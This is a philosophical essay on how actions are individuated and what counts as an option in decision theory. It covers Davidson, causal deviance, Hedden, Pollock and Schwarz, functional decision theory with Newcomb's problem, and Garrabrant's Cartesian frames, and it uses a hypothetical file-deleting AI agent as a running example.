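Related objections are harder to answer. Terence Parsons asked why, if alerting the burglar was turning on the light, we can't infer that the man turned on the burglar and alerted the light. Davidson answered that the alerting, strictly speaking, was something the man's action caused, so its object need not carry over to the action. He gave a similar answer about someone who arms a catapult slowly by turning its crank rapidly, saying that the two speeds belong to different events. But when a woman swims the Channel in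 record time, a single event is fast for a swim and slow for a Channel crossing. Davidson admitted that he had no satisfactory treatment of this, though he noted that the same problem arises with "tall", which we apply by different standards to people and giraffes.

*Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency* offers Davidson's followers a compromise. John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln with a pistol but pulled the trigger with his finger, which suggests that the shooting and the pulling were distinct events. The paper proposes that Booth's action was nevertheless the same in both cases. Davidson's followers can then still count one action, but they have to separate actions from the events that people use to describe them.

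### The climber

All these ways of counting presuppose that the man did something intentionally. Davidson explained intentional action in terms of causes. On his account, a person who acts for a reason has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and together they cause the movement. They must cause it, because people often have reasons that they don't act on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a cream soda and believe that the barber sells it, even though that isn't why he went.

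A desire and a belief can cause the movement they give an agent a reason to make without the agent making it intentionally. Davidson gave an example in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally, and he may not have acted at all. Philosophers call this problem causal deviance.

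The problem can also arise later in the causal chain. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. He certainly fired the gun, but it is doubtful that he killed his enemy intentionally. We can handle this case by requiring that events roughly follow the agent's plan. The climber's case is more difficult because the causal chain goes wrong before his hand moves. Adding that his desire must first make him want to loosen his hold does not help, since that want might unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of saying in general how reasons must cause a movement if it is to be intentional.

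Harry Frankfurt's answer, published in 1978, looked at what happens during the movement instead of what comes before it. He argued that someone who acts guides the movement while making it. A climber who meant to drop his partner would pull his fingers free if the rope stuck to them, and would reach for the latch if he found the rope was also fastened to his hips. The unnerved climber's hand would make no such adjustments.

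This fits the case well, and it explains why a spasm is not an action even when it has a result the person wanted. It is less clear what guidance is in an action as quick as flipping a switch, when there is hardly time to correct anything. A defender can say that the person would have corrected the movement if there had been time, but then guidance depends partly on what would have happened, and critics can again ask what the right kind of connection is. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

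### Counting the disk agent's actions

The disk agent has no body, but Davidson used "bodily movement" broadly enough to include standing still and even mental acts such as deciding and computing, though he set these aside as difficult examples. If we grant that a program can do things intentionally, the agent's movement could be its output or the computation in which it settles on deleting. The output, which is the delete command, is the closer parallel to an arm's motion, because the agent produces it directly and the harness and server carry out everything after it. If the computation counts as the movement, the agent has already acted in the run that crashes before any text comes out, and Davidson's view becomes close to Prichard's.

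Suppose the command is the movement and it runs normally. Davidson would count one action, issuing the command, which people can also describe as deleting the archive, freeing the disk and making the firm miss its deadline. That action was over before the first file disappeared. Goldman would count at least four actions, and more if we include deleting the archive at noon. If actions include their effects, the agent performed three or four overlapping actions, depending on whether the loss of the files and the freeing of the space are one effect or two. Issuing the command took an instant, deleting the archive lasted until the last file was gone, and making the firm miss its deadline lasted until Friday.

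When a permission rule blocks the command, Davidson still counts one action, but "deleting the archive" no longer describes it. When the harness garbles the folder name, the agent deletes the firm's photos unintentionally, much as the officer sank the *Bismarck*. The deletion is still the agent's action because issuing the command was the agent's action.

A case like the climber's can arise here too. Suppose the agent decides to delete the archive and first writes a plan, quoting the command it intends to issue after a final check of the folder. The harness parses the quotation as a command and runs it at once. The agent's choice has then caused the deletion it chose, and the result matches the choice exactly. But if the check would have turned up Friday's records and led the agent to stop, the agent had no more control over the deletion than the climber had over his hand.

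## The view that rational agents choose among decisions

Philosophers of action mostly ask what somebody has done. Decision theorists ask what it would be rational for her to do, so they need to know what she could do instead. Their usual rule is that she should take the option with the highest expected utility. To find this figure for an option *A*, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome *O* by how likely she thinks it is given *A*, and adds up the results:

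EU(*A*) = Σ P(*O* | *A*) × U(*O*)

The formula gives a score to any proposition. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It scores very highly, but there is no sense in which he ought to bring it about now. The rule therefore needs a list of the propositions that count as options. At a roulette table, these are the bets that the rules allow a player to place. Elsewhere, decision theorists have to say what belongs on the list. A person might be choosing among decisions, attempts, bodily movements or completed acts, each of which is a stage of acting.

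### Acts as functions and acts as propositions

The two standard answers in decision theory come from Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage represented an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. One of his examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
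|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act in Savage's sense. The cook weights the outcomes in a row by the probabilities of the two states and picks the row with the best average.

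Jeffrey regarded agents as part of nature, so he did not separate acts from states. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. This allows the probability of an outcome to depend on the act. A government deciding whether to arm or disarm can compare the probability of war if it arms with the probability if it disarms.

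Neither framework settles which functions or propositions a particular person has to choose from. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who finds a blueberry bush but suspects that the berries are tutsan, which is poisonous. Schwarz follows Davidson in counting "I eat a blueberry" and "I eat a berry from this bush" as two descriptions of the same act, but they get different scores. "I eat a blueberry" scores well however worried he is, because blueberries are not poisonous, while "I eat a berry from this bush" takes the risk into account. An option must therefore leave out whatever the agent does not know.

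A description can also assume too much about the agent's success. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, considers a man who would rather go to a movie than stay home with a book. He can get there only by bus, and he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the drivers are on strike. The possible strike matters to his decision, but it does not affect the expected utility of going to the movie, which is an average over only the cases in which he goes. This calculation assumes that the agent can perform any of his options without fail, an assumption Pollock calls "action omnipotence."

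Some decision theorists told Pollock that their theory is pure mathematics and does not specify what its "acts" are. He did not object, but he pointed out that the theory then cannot be used to decide what to do until someone adds a theory of options. Savage's and Jeffrey's own examples, such as taking a bottle of red wine to a dinner party, are ordinary acts that can go wrong.

### Jane at the creek

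Hedden's theory of options starts from a similar case. Jane is hiking and comes to a fast creek that reaches mid-thigh. She is able to wade across, and this would be better for her than looking for another crossing or turning back, but she seriously doubts that she can.

Suppose that crossing is worth 10 to Jane, failing midway −20 and turning back 0, and that she gives herself a 0.5 chance of success. If "Jane crosses" is an option, the probability of failing midway given that she crosses is zero, so the option scores 10 and beats turning back. If the option is instead "Jane decides to cross", and we assume that she acts on her decision, she could succeed or fail, so the option scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 and she should turn back. With these values, deciding to cross beats turning back only if her chance of success is greater than two in three.

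Hedden is concerned with what a person ought to do given her own view of the world. If you give a friend with a headache what you reasonably believe are painkillers, you do what you ought in this sense, even if they turn out to be rat poison. He thinks this "ought" has to guide people, provide a standard for criticizing them, and predict what they will do if they are rational. From these roles he derives three constraints on options:

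- **Ability.** An agent is able to take any option she has.
- **Belief.** She believes that she is able to take it.
- **Dependence on mental states alone.** Any agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

He supports the last constraint with the example of Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane and faces a similar creek but cannot cross it. If options were whatever people can in fact do, Jane ought to cross and Twin Jane ought to go home, although neither could discover this by thinking about her situation. If both went home, only Jane would be open to criticism.

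A person's options can't be whatever she *believes* she can do either. Twin Jane might be wrongly confident that she can cross, and this view would then imply that she ought to do something impossible. Defining options as what a person *knows* she can do also fails, because if both women are confident of crossing, only Jane knows that she can, so they again have different options.

Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she is able to make at that moment. This meets all three constraints if what she can decide depends only on her mind, as several theories of decision imply. Michael Bratman, for example, holds that people can decide to do anything unless they believe that the decision would be ineffective. Kavka's toxin puzzle supports him, since the man who expects not to drink the toxin seems unable to decide to drink it. Anscombe was more permissive, and thought that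 a prisoner on his way to interrogation can decide not to betray his comrades even if he knows he will crack. Hedden's proposal also meets the constraints on Anscombe's view, because a person who can make any decision does not need to check which ones are open to her.

According to Koon's *Options Must Be External* (2020), Hedden later dropped the belief constraint because people can believe they are able to do something without being certain of it. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon, and in fact she can. Reaching the other side is worth 10 to her and falling is worth −1,000. Walking across meets the requirements of ability and belief and has a value of 10, but deciding to walk across has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. This strengthens Hedden's case for decisions, because the calculation has to include the possibility of failure,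 and excluding acts that people doubt they can perform does not ensure that it does.

Hedden attributes the view that options are actual abilities to Jeffrey and to David Lewis, another founder of modern decision theory. *What are our options? (again)*, a blog post, disputes this. Lewis required options to form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, and each option had to be a most detailed proposition that the agent can make true at will. Suppose "Jane crosses" is an option. It implies that she is strong enough to cross, so the most detailed version of turning back is "Jane turns back and is strong enough to cross". No option then covers the possibility that she is too weak, and she cannot make it true that she is. The options therefore do not form a partition, so crossing is not an option. But the same reasoning excludes nearly everything else, because almost any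 act can be combined with a fact the agent cannot change. The post concludes that Lewis's definition often leaves people with no options at all, which is a worse defect than the one Hedden alleged.

### What follows if options are decisions

Treating options as decisions changes some verdicts about what an agent should do. In one of Hedden's cases, a man would like to skip church tomorrow. He believes that God punishes people who decide to stay home but not people who oversleep. Suppose a morning at home is worth 5 to him, God's punishment −30 and going to church 0, and that he thinks nine in ten of his absences would be due to a faulty alarm clock. Staying home then scores 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 2, which is better than going, but deciding to stay home scores 5 − 30 = −25, which is worse. Only the second figure should matter to him as he deliberates, because he can't decide to oversleep by accident.

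Hedden also uses his theory to resolve a puzzle from Roderick Chisholm. A professor is invited to write an article. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes it, the worst is that he accepts and never writes it, and declining falls in between. He is able to write the article, but he believes that if he accepts he will procrastinate. If the options are accepting and declining, he ought to decline. If the options are declining, accepting and writing the article, and accepting without writing it, he ought to accept and write it, which he cannot do if he declines.

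For Hedden, the professor's only options are the decisions open to him now. Any decision to accept would probably lead to the worst outcome, so he ought to decline. Hedden allows that the professor can still be criticized on other grounds. He may be irrational in being weak-willed, or he may lack good evidence that he is weak-willed.

Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, applies a related idea to an objection to causal decision theory, which ranks options by what they would bring about. Lil can press a button that permanently deactivates all androids. She would mildly like to be rid of them and very much wants to live. She thinks there is a 0.01 chance that she is an android, but she knows that only androids are likely to press such buttons. Bales sets the value of pressing at 5 if she is human and −95 if she is an android, and the value of refraining at 0. Pressing would not cause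 her to be an android, so its expected value is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 95 = 4, and the theory ranks it above refraining. Pressing looks irrational, though, because it would be strong evidence that she is about to die.

Bales replies that the options are intentions, which people can reconsider before they act. Once Lil intends to press, she becomes almost certain that she is an android, and keeping the intention now has an expected utility of 0.99 × (−95) + 0.01 × 5 = −94, so she drops it. If she foresees this, she will not form the intention, since changing her mind takes effort. The defense depends on a particular account of when people should reconsider their intentions, but it means that a critic of causal decision theory has to say what Lil's options are before calling the theory's verdict wrong.

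### Koon's dying duplicates

Hedden prefers decisions because he thinks nothing else meets his constraints. Koon argues that nothing can meet them, because ability and dependence on mental states alone together imply that nobody has any options:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be another agent in exactly the same mental state who ceases to exist immediately afterwards. She might be about to be hit by a bus she has not seen.
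2. This duplicate cannot take any of the options she seems to have, because even making a decision takes some time.
3. By the ability constraint, the duplicate therefore has no options.
4. So for every agent at every moment, there could be a duplicate who has no options.
5. Agents in the same mental state have the same options, so an agent who could have a duplicate without options has none herself.
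6. Therefore, nobody ever has any options.

Since the conclusion is absurd, at least one step must be wrong. It is hard to deny that such a duplicate is possible. Hedden has said in another context that ideally rational agents would decide instantly, but this does not help him with the second step, because human beings take time to decide and they have options. Koon also keeps the ability constraint. Without it, people would be at fault for not having cured cancer, and anyone who died suddenly could be blamed for decisions she did not live to make. He therefore rejects the claim that options depend on mental states alone.

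Hedden had considered a similar threat, Harry Frankfurt's demon, who watches a person's brain and will strike him down if he is about to make a certain decision. Hedden answered that no requirements of rationality apply to someone whom a demon is obstructing in this way. Koon replies with the case of a man who can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from deciding to jump but would not interfere with the other two decisions. The man buys the tickets, but he should have invested, and the angel's presence does not excuse him.

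Hedden later restricted the exemption to cases where the demon blocks the option that seems best to the agent. Koon responded by replacing the angel with an imp who would prevent only the investment. The man would still be gravely irrational to choose the woodchipper over the tickets.

These replies do not fully settle the case of the dying duplicate. The man in Koon's examples has some choices left, but the duplicate has none, so it is more plausible in her case that rationality requires nothing of her. Hedden could exempt her and require only that non-exempt agents with the same mental states have the same options. But whether a person is exempt would then depend on facts outside her mind, such as whether a bus is approaching. Koon has shown that nothing in a person's mind guarantees that she has a choice, but it does not follow that decisions are the wrong things to compare.

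His own proposal treats mental and bodily acts alike. He starts with the smallest units that an agent consciously controls, usually single muscles or mental faculties. An atomic movement specifies exactly what the agent does with one unit over a short interval. An option assigns one atomic movement to every unit she controls, provided she can perform the whole combination. Any two options exclude each other, and there is only one correct list of options, so the professor's puzzle does not arise.

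An agent has an enormous number of options. Even one with only ten muscles, each of which could do three things, would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Koon accepts this and notes that decisions multiply in the same way, since one can decide to set out for Damascus with the left foot first or the right.

Jane's case does not favor decisions over Koon's movements. Suppose her option is to move her legs as wading requires. If she is sure that her legs will move as she decides, this option scores −5, just as deciding to cross does, because the current may still carry her off. "Jane crosses" is a problem because it implies that she succeeds, which a description of her leg movements does not.

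However, describing options as movements also assumes success, though less of it, since muscles can fail too. Schwarz notes that if raising his arms were an option, it would rule out his being paralyzed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.01 chance that he has just become paralyzed, which would be worth −1,000 to him. Keeping his arms down then scores about −10 and raising them scores 0, so he ought to raise them, even though the wish not to be paralyzed is no reason to raise one's arms.

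### Pollock's conditional policies

If movements can fail, it seems natural to look for a mental act that cannot. Pollock considered deciding and trying, and rejected both.

Pollock doubted that people can always decide, since an addicted smoker may be unable to decide to quit. He also thought that a decision can have consequences that are irrelevant to whether the act is a good idea. If he decided to run for Congress, his wife might be angry and he might feel guilty. If he actually ran, she might get excited, and he would see that it was the right thing to do. Hedden reasonably replies that Pollock cannot run without deciding to, so running would also mean living through the anger, and that his wife's later excitement also counts in favor of the decision.

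Another of Pollock's objections is harder to answer. Pollock might decide to go to the grocery store this afternoon, then be so distracted by other tasks that he never goes. That possibility lowers the expected utility of deciding to go, but he does not think it affects whether he should go. Hedden has to count it, for the same reason that he tells the professor to decline. They disagree about whether a person should treat her own unreliability as a fact about the world, like a bus strike, or as something she ought to correct. Hedden's view is better advice for someone who cannot change her habits, but it gives someone who can change them an excuse not to. Hedden would add that she can still be criticized for the habit itself.

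Volitionists treated trying as basic because people can try even when their bodies fail. Pollock replied that people cannot always try. If someone incinerates a wooden block in front of you and then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. If he only tricked you into thinking he had incinerated it, you still cannot try, although somebody else could paint it. Whether people can try depends on what they believe when they act. Because they always decide at least slightly before they act, they can never be certain that they will be able to try.

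Pollock therefore kept ordinary acts as the things people choose and changed how to score them. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. Act *A* would bring you another $10, but you have only a 50 percent chance of being able to try it. Act *B* would bring you another $1, and you are certain to be able to try it. Either act will succeed if you try it. You should clearly choose *A*. But if we multiply the total you would have after trying each act by the chance of being able to try it, *A* scores 0.5 × $20 = $10 and *B* scores $11. This method wrongly discounts the $10 that you will get anyway. If we count only what each act adds, *A* scores 0.5 × $10 = $5 and *B* scores $1.

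Pollock's general formula compares trying an act with doing none of the alternatives:

Score(*A*) = P(can try *A*) × [EV(try *A*) − EV(do nothing | can try *A*)]

EV is the expected value of what happens. We condition the last term on the agent being able to try *A*, because learning that the agent can try it may itself raise the expected value. Suppose you have no money but a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill, and *A* is the pointless act of turning the bill around in your hand. You can only try this if you have the $20. Comparing trying with doing nothing in general would therefore credit *A* with the whole $20, so we compare it with doing nothing when you already have the bill, which gives *A* no credit.

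He proved that ranking acts by this score is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try *A* if you can try *A*, and otherwise do nothing" by their expected value. In his view, choosing an act means adopting such a policy. If Jane is certain that she can try to cross, her score is again −5. If there is a 0.2 chance that rangers will close the path before she reaches the water, her score is 0.8 × (−5) = −4, and turning back is still better.

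With the formula, decision theory can evaluate ordinary acts without assuming that people always succeed in them. But the formula does not provide an option that is certain to be available, because a bus could hit someone before she finishes adopting a policy, just as it could before she finishes deciding. This may not trouble Pollock, who wanted a correct way to compare acts and did not share Hedden's aim of making options depend on the mind alone.

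### Schwarz's virtual options

Schwarz tries to find options of which an agent can be certain. He says that an agent *can* do something if one of her available decisions would bring it about, and that a decision is available if she would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. He then proposes three conditions on a list of options:

- **Ability.** A proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true. If a driver can only turn left or right, taking off into the sky is not on the list, however pleasant it would be.
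- **Cover.** For anything the agent can make true, the list contains an option that would make it true if she chose it. The driver's list must include an option that leads to turning right as well as one that leads to turning left.
- **Maximality.** No option on the list implies another. If raising the left hand and raising the right hand are on it, raising a hand is not.

Many theories also imply that an agent can become certain that he is taking an option just by deciding to take it. This explains why eating the blueberry is not an option for someone who has a blueberry and a tutsan berry in front of him and cannot tell them apart. He can eat the blueberry, but no decision could make him certain that he is eating it.

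This demand for certainty conflicts with Cover. Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman controls his aim so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of settings of his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each setting, and the demand for certainty requires that he be able to become certain of any option by deciding on it. But "I aim at the target" does not distinguish between the settings, and he would not understand a precise description of the forces in his joints.

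Decisions have the same three problems as outward acts: they are too coarse, agents cannot be certain of them, and circumstances can make them unavailable. "I decide to shoot at the target" is as unspecific as the act it describes. If a shooter's options included a decision to set his joints in one exact configuration, and somebody offered him a prize for that configuration, he would be irrational not to win it, even though he has no idea which configuration it is. Schwarz adds that people can be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it, and that a demon might prevent the decision.

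In Jeffrey's second theory, which Schwarz thinks contains an important insight, choosing is like accepting a gamble. A robot on a slippery floor has the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying where it is with probability 0.2, rather than the option of simply moving left. But if the robot learns that the floor is more slippery than it thought, the probabilities might change to 0.5 and 0.5. Jeffrey's theory does not explain how the robot could work this out.

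Schwarz's solution is to give the robot a new symbol for each signal it can send to its motors. If *X* is the signal that usually moves it left, *X*\* is the symbol for *X*, and choosing *X*\* causes the robot to send *X*. The symbol does not describe the signal or anything else in the world. The robot connects it to ordinary events only through probabilities learned from experience, such as a 0.8 chance of moving left given *X*\*. When the floor gets wetter, the robot changes this probability and keeps the symbol. Schwarz calls such options "virtual" and thinks that human choice works in roughly the same way, with inner states that control behavior taking the role of the motor signals.

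The marksman can have thousands of these symbols without knowing anything about the forces in his joints. He can be certain which one he has chosen, because the symbols describe nothing, so his certainty doesn't commit him to any claim about the world. Jane can have one for the inner state that starts her wading. If the probability that she gets across given this symbol is 0.5, choosing it scores −5.

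Schwarz notes that the proposal resembles standard practice in artificial intelligence. Sutton and Barto's "north", which counts as an action even at the edge of the grid, is much like one of these symbols. The disk agent's "delete" could likewise be a label whose usual results include a refusal one time in ten.

The ability condition is still hard to meet, because a demon might prevent an agent from entering the inner state that belongs to one of her symbols. Schwarz admits that he meets it only by restricting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, much as Hedden exempted people whom a demon is obstructing.

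He also describes a case that this restriction handles badly. Suppose you suspect that a demon will strike you down if he sees that you are about to decide to turn left. That seems to be a reason against deciding to turn left. But if you do decide to turn left, the demon has not prevented you, so the probability of being struck down given that decision is zero. Treating a decision as an option leaves out the danger of failing to decide, just as treating "Jane crosses" as an option left out the danger of failing to cross. Evaluating an attempt to decide would only postpone the problem, since the demon could prevent the attempt too.

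In a later paper, *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz concludes that options that are always available, and that agents are always certain of, are a useful fiction. When a robot chooses one, its decision module in fact sends a current down a wire, a physical event that a fault could prevent and that the robot may know nothing about. If he is right, the options that a rational agent compares are labels it uses for the start of the process that leads from choosing to changing the world, not any stage of that process. An engineer who inspected the robot would then find the current and the stored label but no infallible act of choosing.

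## Views that give a choice no fixed physical boundary

Volitionists, Davidson and most decision theorists disagree about which event is the action, but they all look for it in one agent at one time. Two ideas from agent foundations, the study of mathematical models of agents, drop that assumption. The first is that a choice is the result of a computation and isn't tied to any particular place where the computation runs. The second is that the line between an agent's choice and its surroundings is part of how somebody describes the situation, and people can draw it in more than one place.

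### Newcomb's problem

The idea that a choice is the result of a computation comes from work on a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A woman faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. Yesterday a predictor, who has been right in 99 percent of similar cases, put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nobody can change the contents now.

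| | He predicted that she would take only B | He predicted that she would take both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is 99 percent accurate whichever way people decide, those who take only B receive an average of $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0), and those who take both receive an average of $11,000 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000).

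Evidential decision theory ranks an option by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, so it favors taking only B. Causal decision theory favors taking both, because nothing the woman does now can fill or empty box B. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, agree with evidential decision theorists that she should take only B, but for a different reason. They think she should regard her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in her beliefs and goals and returns an action. She should ask which output of this function would have the best results, rather than which physical act would. The predictor worked by building a model of her reasoning, in his head or on a computer. If the model is accurate,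 its output matches the decision she is about to make. So when she imagines deciding to take only B, she should also imagine that the model produced the same decision, which means that box B is probably full.

In this sense, the predictor responds to her choice before she has produced any output, although nothing travels back in time. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because both depend on the same arithmetic, even though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators are pink, their colors do not depend on each other in this way, because choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

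The theory therefore ignores some correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under the simplest version of evidential decision theory, she should not smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. Under functional decision theory, she should smoke, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and her risk of cancer is therefore the same whatever she decides.

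Yudkowsky and Soares also consider two agents in separate rooms who reason identically. Each can cooperate or defect. They receive $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because her act has no causal influence on her twin. A functional decision theorist asks what conclusion their shared reasoning should reach, and cooperates. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe this as a kind of control over her twin, because she controls the output of her algorithm and her twin runs the same one.

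Yudkowsky and Soares use the distinction between types and tokens to say what an agent controls. The word "the" appears many times on this page, and each appearance is a token of one type. An agent following causal decision theory considers what would happen if one token, her act at that moment, were different, while an agent following functional decision theory considers what would happen if the type were different, along with everything that depends on it. If a choice is a type, each run of the computation has a time and a place, but asking where the choice itself happened makes as little sense as asking where 6288 + 1048 equals 7336.

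Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations ultimately are, and their theory is about how to decide, not what an action is. Someone could follow their advice and still agree with Davidson that the woman's action is the movement of her hand toward the box.

The disk agent would meet a predictor of this kind if the firm first ran it on the dummy server and connected it to the real one only if it spared the dummy archive. If the agent is deterministic and gets the same input both times, the two runs must end the same way. A functional decision theorist would treat them as one choice with two outputs, and the agent could not plan to spare the dummy archive and delete the real one. If the agent picks its command at random, with the 0.7 chance of deletion assumed earlier, the runs share only the probabilities of each command and can end differently. It would spare the dummy archive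 and then delete the real one in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of cases.

### Judging one run or all of them

An agent who chooses for every run of her algorithm at once may do badly in the run she is in. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines a man who is the last person left in the universe and has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated him and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that he would take the right one. She left a note saying that she had predicted he would take the right box. Under functional decision theory, he should take the left box even though he can see the bomb, because if his algorithm returns "left", the simulation almost certainly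 returned "left" too, and the predictor would then have put no bomb there.

MacAskill thinks that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one, and that a theory which denies this cannot be right. Abram Demski, who works on such theories, replied that the man is in a situation that people who take the left box almost never reach. He compares the man to a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost, and now complains about the odds. Always taking the left box kills him once in 10²⁴ cases, while always taking the right box costs him $100 nearly every time, so the first rule is better unless he values his life at more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴).

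Demski is right about which rule it would have been better to have, but the man can still take the other box, whereas a gambler who has lost cannot withdraw his bet. MacAskill suspects that the two sides are evaluating different things, since the best rule may sometimes require a bad act. He would assess acts, rules and characters separately, each by its effects. It may then be right to defect against one's twin on a particular occasion and also right to become someone who cooperates, if other people can tell what kind of person one is. Schwarz likewise defends taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A person who sees $1 million in box B is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both, even though most people who reason this way find box B empty.

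A reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out that if the simulated man also sees a bomb, the real man cannot tell whether he is real. Taking the left box would then kill him if he is real. If he is simulated, it would do nothing to him but would save the real man $100. Someone who cares only about himself therefore has a reason to take the right box that someone who cares equally about every copy of himself lacks. So even if one choice covers several runs, an agent may need to know which run he is in to work out what the choice is worth to him.

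### Whether there is a fact about which computation runs

All of this assumes that the predictor and the woman run the same computation, or at least that his model represents hers. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. It may add the numbers and reverse the sign of the result, or it may do the same sum in the notation of its own country, where a minus sign means that a number is positive. MacAskill holds that nothing in the two machines settles which of these it does, and that people settle it by deciding how to read the display.

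If so, whether the predictor ran the woman's computation depends on how somebody reads the symbols in his model. Under functional decision theory, she should take only B on a reading where he did, and both on a reading where he did not. Schweizer describes a more extreme version of this worry from the philosophy of mind, a family of "trivialization arguments" that some mapping connects any sufficiently complex physical system, even a bucket of water, with virtually any computation. MacAskill adds that part of the US economy might match the woman's decision function under some mapping. She would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice, which could alter the value of each option for no sensible reason.

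One reader replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their states correspond one to one, and that this is all the theory needs. If the predictor's simulation is in French, the woman can consider her taking one box and the simulation's printing "une boîte" together. The simulation may run faster or use more power than she does, but these differences do not matter, because the predictor did not use them to decide how to fill the box.

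This answers the calculator case well. The predictor put money in the box when he saw certain words, which gives the woman a reason to pair those words with one of her options. The answer is weaker against the bucket of water, because strange mappings are correspondences too. A defender could require that the correspondence also hold for inputs the system never received. Most strange mappings fail this test, because they match only what the water actually did. The defender would still have to show that no unwanted mapping passes.

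Demski replies that other people need such facts too. Anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computation a brain performs must believe that there is a fact about which computation that is. He also points out that many decision theorists already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are subjective, so some indeterminacy should not shock them. But he grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less, and that the difficulty of excluding cases like the economy is one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account.

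Near copies are harder because they are not isomorphic. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) asks whether a change in one person's algorithm would change his brother's, or whether a change in one version of the language model Claude would change the next version. The theory must cover such cases, since few predictors have a perfect model of anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, but they give no way to measure how much remains.

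A predictor may also work without a model. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor bases his prediction on nationality. Demski accepts that the woman should then take both boxes, because her nationality does not depend on what her algorithm returns. This is consistent, but MacAskill observes that many people who favor taking one box do so because the predictor is reliable, and do not care how he makes his predictions.

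Even if everyone agreed on which function the woman computes, asking what would happen if it gave a different output would be a problem. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If hers returns "take both", then its returning "take only B" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their view is that there is no satisfactory theory of such impossible suppositions. But they note that mathematicians do reason about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be impossible.

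Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that people seldom have to suppose anything impossible. The woman does not know which function she computes, so she can ask what would happen if her algorithm, whichever it is, led her to take only B. She could have had such an algorithm. The difficulty remains for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs, such as a program that can read its own source code, and researchers developed functional decision theory partly for such agents. Kocurek thinks that even this agent could cope by reinterpreting the terms in which it states the supposition, though the details are unsettled.

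### Options as rows in a table

Functional decision theory gives a choice no single location but still depends on a fact about what the agent computes. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant assumes less in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). He observes that standard models must specify an agent's output, so a theorist has to decide whether a speaker's output is mouth movements or words. He prefers to ask which facts about the world the agent can make true or false.

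A *Cartesian frame* is a triple *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of options open to the agent, and *E* is the set of states the environment may be in. The dot is a function that gives the possible world *a* · *e*, from a set *W*, that results when the agent takes option *a* and the environment is in state *e*. A small frame can be written as a table like Savage's for the cook, with a row for each option and a column for each state.

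A fact about the world, such as a lamp's being lit, corresponds to the set *S* of worlds in which it holds. In his slides for a talk, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant defines what an agent can do about such a fact:

Ensure(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : for some *a* in *A*, *a* · *e* is in *S* for every *e* in *E*}

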